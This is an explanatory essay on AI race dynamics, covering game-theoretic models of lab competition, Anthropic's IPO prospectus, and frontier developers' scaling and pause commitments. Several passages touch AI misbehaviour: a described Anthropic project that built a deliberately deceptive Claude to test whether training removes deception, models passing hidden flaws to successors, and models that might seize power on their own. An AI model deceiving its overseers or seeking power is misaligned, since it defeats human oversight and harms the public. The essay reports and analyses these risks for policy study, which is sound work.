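Adding labs gives each lab less reason to hold back, because each counts a smaller fraction of the total harm and has more rivals from whom it could take the prize. In the model, two labs spend 11% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Four labs spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%.

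For these figures, Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share. If each extra lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may spend less on capability research as the number of labs grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculated, which range from one lab to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model, a fixed pool of resources is divided among the companies, and having more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. In a large enough market, the model's companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which resembles Tan's suicide region.

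In Gan's model, one lab's restraint helps, but not much. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three did the same. But if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps by surviving, one lab's modest restraint makes the others speed up slightly. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, and that the White House Accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

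He also finds that labs would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and win the prize by rushing. This result holds only if publication is complete and instant, and it doesn't account for foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured how strongly a head start affects commercial leadership in AI. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the prize at a level that would lead them to do so. This largely guarantees that the prize makes up most of the hurdle. Gan acknowledges this and presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario.

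The calibration also fails in some plausible cases. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no prize strength makes 50% an equilibrium. If the prize strength stays at its original value, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff spend 95% on capability research, because each month of a short takeoff is so dangerous that getting through it quickly becomes more attractive.

The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting the future and ignoring harm to others are then enough to push labs past 50% without any prize. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%, though these aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed. If the chance at full speed were in that range, labs in this model would still race, but mostly for reasons other than the prize.

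The case for going slowly depends on safety knowledge building up over time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The 69 months also depend on each lab's computing power doubling every six months, which multiplies it by about 2,900 over that period. By the end, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its entire supply at the start. If computing power grew more slowly, the same share would take much longer to do the same work.

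### Which assumptions matter, and what could test them

The labs in Gan's model set their research shares once, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, which is probably the main reason they can show restraint without a binding rule. Gan acknowledges that labs able to respond to one another might behave differently.

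Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's may fit different stages of development. While AI systems improve gradually and no single release settles the outcome, a company can slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again if necessary. If one deployment would give its owner permanent dominance, rivals would have no later chance to punish the company that goes first, so companies may stop holding back shortly before that point. Tan expects something similar even with perfect monitoring, because a trailing company that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

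The models also differ in what the players lose in a catastrophe. Gan's labs and Fudenberg and Koh's companies lose only their own future profits. An executive who also cares about staying alive, or about other people, has more to lose and should be more willing to slow down. In Tan's model, caring more at best makes no difference, because the player can't prevent the catastrophe by waiting. Evidence that AI executives are sincerely afraid would therefore support a prediction of restraint only if they also believe their own restraint would reduce the danger.

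Executives' stated preferences don't help much in choosing between the models, because in every model there are conditions under which rivals would rather all hold back than all race. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Tan's players in the suicide region and Gan's racing labs could have the same preference.

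Rivals' behaviour would be more informative. If a leading developer visibly slowed down for long enough to matter, Tan's model implies that rivals would carry on as before, while Gan's implies that they would slow somewhat, at least with his baseline numbers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could match the slowdown if they expected it to last. A single case wouldn't settle the question, because rivals might slow down for their own reasons, such as a chip shortage or an accident.

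Researchers could also measure the advantage of a head start by tracking whether customers who switch to a new leading model stay with it after competitors catch up. If most leave within months, the advantage is smaller than Tan assumes. Gan could use the same data to estimate the strength of the advantage instead of choosing it to fit. Researchers would learn little from this about a system powerful enough to end the competition for good. Outside evaluators could measure how long rivals take to find out about a new capability inside a company, since that delay determines whether Fudenberg and Koh's companies can trust each other in the middle range.

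The hazard rate is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can observe how often a disaster of this kind happens. Yet it determines which row of Fudenberg and Koh's table applies. If two people put the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% and 30%, they could reasonably disagree about whether profit-seeking companies would ever slow down, even if they agreed about everything else in the model.

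## What pushes a developer to train the most capable model it can?

Economic models of an AI race assume that a company profits from being ahead. Gan even chose the size of the prize so that the labs in his model would behave as he expected. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided better evidence about the motive on 26 October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. In a prospectus, a company tells investors how it plans to make money and what could stop it, and false statements carry legal risk.

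Companies about to sell shares commonly list a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. So if Anthropic warns that a safety measure could reduce its revenue, we learn that it recognizes the risk, but not how much revenue it expects to lose.

### Selling a better model

Anthropic charges customers mainly by how much they use its models, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence". Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), so the company has to keep earning their business.

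The third quarter of 2026 provides a rough test of whether a developer needs the most capable model to keep its customers. Anthropic's revenue rose about 150% between the first quarter and the second, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to a period of lower quality in Anthropic's models. Users disliked several of its releases, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If he is right, falling behind slows a developer's revenue growth within months.

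But Astra came out only in the last month of the quarter, so it can't account for much of the slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, which would limit sales however good the models were. Mowshowitz expected growth to recover after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But Opus 5.5 also cost customers about 40% less per task than the previous model, so a recovery wouldn't show whether customers were responding to its ability or its price.

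### Paying for the chips

Anthropic has committed to buying far more computing power than its present revenue can cover. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), an investment newsletter, reports that an amended filing of 2 November listed commitments of $895 billion through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. Anthropic can't cancel most of these contracts if demand falls. The largest exception reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

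Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. It told investors that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, and it would presumably need much more capable models to take a large share of that. If growth is slower than expected, the fixed costs could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

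The contracts also change the cost of training. Once a company must pay for chips whether or not it uses them, the real cost of a training run is what those chips could have earned from customers. That cost is high when customers are queuing and close to zero when demand is weak, so a slump in sales could make a huge training run look cheap.

These pressures leave room for a short delay. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning that news broke of a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. The rise is hard to interpret because a stock index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares. A permanent halt would be far more expensive, because Anthropic would still have bills to pay for years after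 rivals had overtaken Claude.

Ordinary shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders can therefore put safety before profit, but Anthropic still needs enough money to pay for chips.

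### Using one model to build the next

Internal deployment gives a developer another reason to want a stronger model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to use its models in its own research. Staff first wrote code by hand, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic places at an unknown future date, agents could build and train their successors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

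METR's evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, tried to measure how much this helps. According to Tech Trenches, they found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would advance at 1.2 times its old pace without its own use of AI and at 2 times with it. A company that gave up using AI this way for six months would then fall behind an otherwise identical rival by almost five months of progress at the old pace.

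These numbers are shaky because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and because progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier ones. But even a much smaller effect would matter, because each improvement helps produce the next.

Anthropic told investors that using AI in its research has dangers as well as advantages. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes its warning that this use may make capabilities advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A model could also pass its flaws on to its successors in ways that are hard to detect. But NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors, and that pauses in training could delay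 revenue.

Neglecting safety can also cost a developer money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says that if Anthropic discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". That risk gives a purely commercial company a reason to test a model carefully before selling it, but much less reason not to train it.

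### Keeping good researchers

Developers may also fear that researchers will leave if they can't work with the strongest models and plenty of computing power. This fear is plausible, and losing researchers would be costly. In September 2026 Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees, with more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee.

Competition for staff could push a developer towards capability or towards safety, depending on whom it is trying to hire, and there is little public evidence about which effect is larger. The best-known examples involve people who wanted more caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after becoming disillusioned with its approach to safety, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice.

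### What would remain without a rival

If every other developer disappeared, Anthropic would still expect to profit from a model that could do more of the world's work, but it could take its time. In Gan's model, labs slowed down enormously once speed no longer helped them win a prize, but they still finished. Competition may therefore affect when a developer builds a dangerous model more than whether it builds one.

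Some people also want very capable AI for reasons that have little to do with money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei recalled that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. He also described a youthful interest in "discovering fundamental scientific truth" in an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025).

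A chief executive isn't a neutral source on his own motives, but Amodei made this choice long before Anthropic existed. Someone with these ambitions has a reason to keep training more capable models after customers are satisfied. A model that answers emails and writes reliable software could be very profitable and still be useless against a disease that human scientists have failed to cure.

A developer that believes in the benefits still has to decide how fast to go. Delay harms people who would have had a cure sooner, while a catastrophe could destroy the benefits altogether. Amodei concludes that developers should slow down but that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

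The belief that a careful developer should be at the front is different because it makes sense only if there are other developers. It doesn't require commercial rivalry, so even a charity could hold it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* found the belief well established at Anthropic in 2023, when the company held that leading on safety required building advanced models.

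Vox described a project in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to make a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and see whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, suggested that training might remove naive deception simply because it was inefficient. If so, removing deception from a weak model might reveal little about whether training would work on a model capable of hiding its deception. This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for pushing the frontier forward, since a developer slightly behind the leader could study much the same behaviour.

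### Cheaper, faster and sometimes smaller

Developers compete on more than capability. Besides the savings from Opus 5.5, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25%. It also promised 85% fewer safety interventions on medical and biology questions, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Changes like these can win customers from a rival without making the model any more able to overpower humanity. (Relaxed safeguards may increase other risks.)

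Serving customers also uses computing power that could have gone into training. But in the first half of 2026, it took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending, compared with up to 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Customers were asking for more than Anthropic could supply, so it was apparently giving up immediate sales for the sake of later models. The 66% includes internal use and probably work on making models cheaper, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Even so, this split is stronger evidence of a push for capability than executives' statements about their motives.

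OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a stronger model than GPT-4.5, which had come out earlier that year, especially at maths and programming. Yet Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power. Epoch had to infer the figures because OpenAI hadn't published them. Using less training compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has stopped pushing for more capable models.

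The explanation is that GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pretraining run, while GPT-5 owed more to post-training, which could improve a model's reasoning with much less computing power than another big increase in pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old recipe uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for post-training, and the new one uses 30 and 20. The total falls from 101 to 50, but the new model is still better if the extra 19 units of post-training add more ability than the loss of 70 units of pretraining takes away. GPT-5 could also spend longer working on a hard question, which increases the computing power needed to run a model but not to train it.

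OpenAI probably had commercial reasons for its choice too, since a smaller model is cheaper to serve and quicker to experiment on. It might have built something stronger by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may not have been the most capable model it could train. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to make progress, which is different from stopping at a safe level. Epoch also expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more.

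### Can competition make developers safer?

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and market forces then push other companies to copy it. The term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

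This could well work, since the companies want many of the same people. But Amodei is relying on his own recollection, and he reports only that rivals became interested, not that they changed what they did. The effect is probably strongest for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival can copy a published safety method without falling behind, but copying a slowdown means giving up some of its own progress. Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

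Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) centred his objection on this tension in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December. He argued that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws its rivals into both races. He thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", so the improvement in safety isn't worth the extra speed.

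Mowshowitz also pointed to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Without leading, Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while doing less to speed up everyone else. Mowshowitz liked the hiring mechanism but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, giving the companies they rejected a false impression of what matters to recruits.

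*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely worried, but argued that when such a company builds AI anyway, it makes building AI seem acceptable for everybody. Dropping to second place wouldn't answer this criticism.

Much of this dispute depends on how far good practices can reduce the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, spreading good practices could justify some acceleration. But if even the best available practices would fail on much stronger systems, spreading them achieves little, and the time lost to acceleration matters more.

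### Greatest capability or just more customers?

One way to sort these pressures is to ask what would happen to each if rivals disappeared, or if customers stopped paying extra for more capable models.

| Pressure | Without rivals | If customers stopped paying for extra capability |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from new models | Remains, but is less urgent | Shifts to price, speed and convenience |
| Repaying investment in computing | Remains | Shifts to selling cheaper services to more people |
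| Recruitment | Mostly disappears | Remains for researchers who want to work at the frontier |
| Using a model to build the next one | Remains, but there is no lead to lose | Remains only if the developer has other reasons to want progress |
| Scientific ambition and belief in the benefits | Remain | Remain |
| Wanting a careful developer at the front | Disappears | Remains while others continue |

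The desire for revenue and the need to pay for chips therefore push a developer toward the most capable model only while customers reward capability. Customers seem to do so at present, though the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence of it. If they instead reward lower prices and fewer interruptions, these pressures lead only to commercial rivalry. Scientific ambition and belief in the benefits of AI don't depend on what customers reward, and using models in research lets people with those motives act on them faster.

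A developer can have a strong reason to build a more capable model and still be willing to stop. Amodei has nearly every motive in the table, yet he says Anthropic would stop if it decided that AI couldn't be built safely. How credible that assurance is depends on who makes the decision, what evidence would persuade them, and whether the company has bound itself in advance.

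## What have developers promised to do at a dangerous threshold?

Amodei has given an assurance that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that decision itself when the time came. Several developers have gone further by writing down in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Most of these promises sound alike in summary, so it is important to know their conditions.

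### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

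OpenAI decides whether a rival meets these conditions. It could keep competing with any project that it considered careless or badly motivated, and those are the projects it would probably be most anxious to beat. Two evenly matched projects might also each believe they were ahead, and neither would step aside. Even if the clause worked perfectly, another developer would still race forward to build AGI, with OpenAI's help.

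OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. So it expected to compete until the point at which it would withdraw.

OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But its new principles of April 2026 omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This may help explain the omission, since the Charter would have combined the efforts of two leading projects. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, so it is unclear whether the company still means to honour the clause.

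### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The pause depended on what a model could do, not on how close a rival was. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

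This promise covered training as well as release, so on its face it ruled out racing forward. A model able to overpower humanity is capable of catastrophic harm, so under the promise Anthropic could not have trained one until it knew how to keep the risk acceptable.

After a year, Anthropic reported several minor breaches of its policy's detailed requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, its tests weren't designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that the breaches had created little risk. In the revised policy of October 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. It had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are often bad, but the same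 company had found the breaches, assessed their risk and relaxed the rules.

In a footnote to the second version of the promise, Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

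### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge is that the overall risk depends on every developer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet, but it withdrew the pledge because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare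 for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, according to an argument explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Such a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and avoiding it would give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

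Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic, which now reasons about less careful rivals much as his imaginary company Magma did.

### When Anthropic must now delay

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. It can consider this threshold met in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
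- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together normally give a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the rate gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

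Once a model is highly capable, or soon will be, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its rivals:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay development and deployment? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or soon to have one, can contain the risk | Yes, until its own safety measures are at least as good |
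| At least one has such a model, or soon will, and can't show that it is safe | No |
| It can't tell | No |

The third row describes the kind of race that Cotra had in mind, and Anthropic has made no promise to delay in that case. It clarified in an April 2026 revision that it remains free to pause, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The last row matters too, because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information about its rivals. Since only clear or strong evidence triggers a delay, uncertainty favours carrying on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy similarly made it harder for companies to hold back together.

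Anthropic is obliged to delay only while it thinks it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and spends five of them trying unsuccessfully to make a model safe. Once it no longer thinks its lead is significant, it may proceed with the model, even though the model is no safer than before. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or say how soon a rival must be expected to catch up. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026), Amodei said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the obligation might not last long.

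Anthropic also has thresholds for a model's ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons, but crossing them doesn't trigger a delay under the competitor commitments. Instead, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

#### Who decides, and who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, so Anthropic can remove a commitment that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change.

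Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its policy. The company promises to investigate and, if the breach is real and creates a material safety risk, to tell its board. It may tell the public but doesn't have to. Each year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. Nobody outside the company can punish it under the policy. Separate documents cover Anthropic's legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law, SB 53.

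#### Moving the threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. One revision gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The July revision made the automation threshold harder to cross. Under the new wording, Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if ordinary research slowed to half its old pace and AI then doubled the result, progress would return to its old pace and the threshold wouldn't be crossed. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. But a company that relied on AI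 for half of its progress could still be losing its understanding of how its models are built.

Deciding whether a company has crossed such a threshold involves a lot of judgement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by then.

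On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because that also depends on its rivals' position. It does trigger other plans, including much stronger security and detailed logs of all critical AI development. Later that month, Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. But Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026).

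### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, has two main levels. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open up new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out what safeguards the Critical level should require, and it promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

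This is closer to a promise to stop than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but its Critical level for AI research is very high. A model reaches that level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace was a generation every four weeks. If OpenAI waited for three months at that pace before declaring the level reached, it would already have built about three new generations.

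A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether a model has reached a level. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. By contrast, Anthropic's commitment to delay lapses as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, even if no rival has released anything.

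Google DeepMind set out "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model approached one before the right protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 revision, the company described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This exception is very broad because it doesn't specify how many others must act or how dangerous their models must be. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Internal company councils review the evidence and decide whether the protections are adequate.

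In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. If a model would help significantly without making such an attack possible, Meta would keep developing it but not release it. Meta's senior leaders make the decision. The framework has no separate exception for competitors, but the word "uniquely" has a similar effect, because once a rival releases a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. The promise covers only attacks by people, so it wouldn't apply to a model that might seize power on its own.

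### What sixteen companies agreed in Seoul

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish thresholds beyond which the risks from its models would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below these thresholds.

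The companies' promise made no exception for reckless rivals. Read literally, it is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a developer proceed with a dangerous model because others are close behind. But each company sets its own thresholds and may take many factors into account, so it could argue that a risk is tolerable if the world would face a similar risk anyway. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories did not agree on any penalty for breaking them.

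| Promise | Training or release? | Who decides? | Can a rival's conduct loosen it? | If the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Competition as a whole | OpenAI | Yes, if the rival isn't safety-conscious | No stated penalty |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Both | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but Anthropic must acknowledge the risk | Internal process |
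| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Both, but only for highly capable models | The same, sometimes with the board and Trust | Yes, the duty to delay depends on it | Internal investigation, with public notice optional |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Release at High, training too at Critical | Chief executive, whom a board committee can overrule | Yes, under strict conditions | No stated penalty |
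| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Mainly release and some internal use | Internal councils | Yes, very broadly | No stated penalty |
| Meta, 2025 | Release at High, training too at Critical | Senior leaders | Yes, through the word "uniquely" | No stated penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | Both, in the extreme | Each company | No explicit exception | No penalty |

### Does a competitor clause make a promise credible or empty it?

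Defenders of these clauses think an unconditional promise to stop was never believable. A company that stopped alone might lose its customers and staff without making the world safer, so its leaders would be under enormous pressure to find a way out of the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He thinks people could easily get the false impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it couldn't back out of.

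Some readers disputed this. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer delays a model if the required protections aren't ready. The commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" if this silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both sides have a point. The old policy did allow an exception, but Anthropic had to decide to use it and admit that it was doing so. The new policy changes the default from stopping to continuing when a careless rival is close.

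Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This raises a problem for Amodei's "Race to the Top", which depends partly on recruits choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices. Recruits should give a practice less weight if the company can withdraw it after they join.

A conditional promise can still reward rivals for being careful, which an unconditional one can't. If every leading developer promised to match the others' safety measures, each would have a reason to keep its own measures strong, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such an arrangement is hard to start, because the promise requires nothing of anyone if no developer is already careful. If all of them are careful, it requires each to remain so, but a single careless developer can release all the others. If Anthropic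 had four close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four would take them would be only about 41% (0.8⁴).

Critics reply that the exception covers the very case for which people wanted the promise, because a developer with no close rivals has little reason to hurry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made anyway, including a delay to its Mythos model. That is a fair defence of the company's character, but people wanted a written commitment so that they wouldn't have to trust its future judgement.

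In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the automation threshold. This fits the defenders' prediction that a company will be more honest about danger when honesty has milder consequences. It fits the critics' view equally well, since the consequences were milder because Anthropic didn't have to stop.

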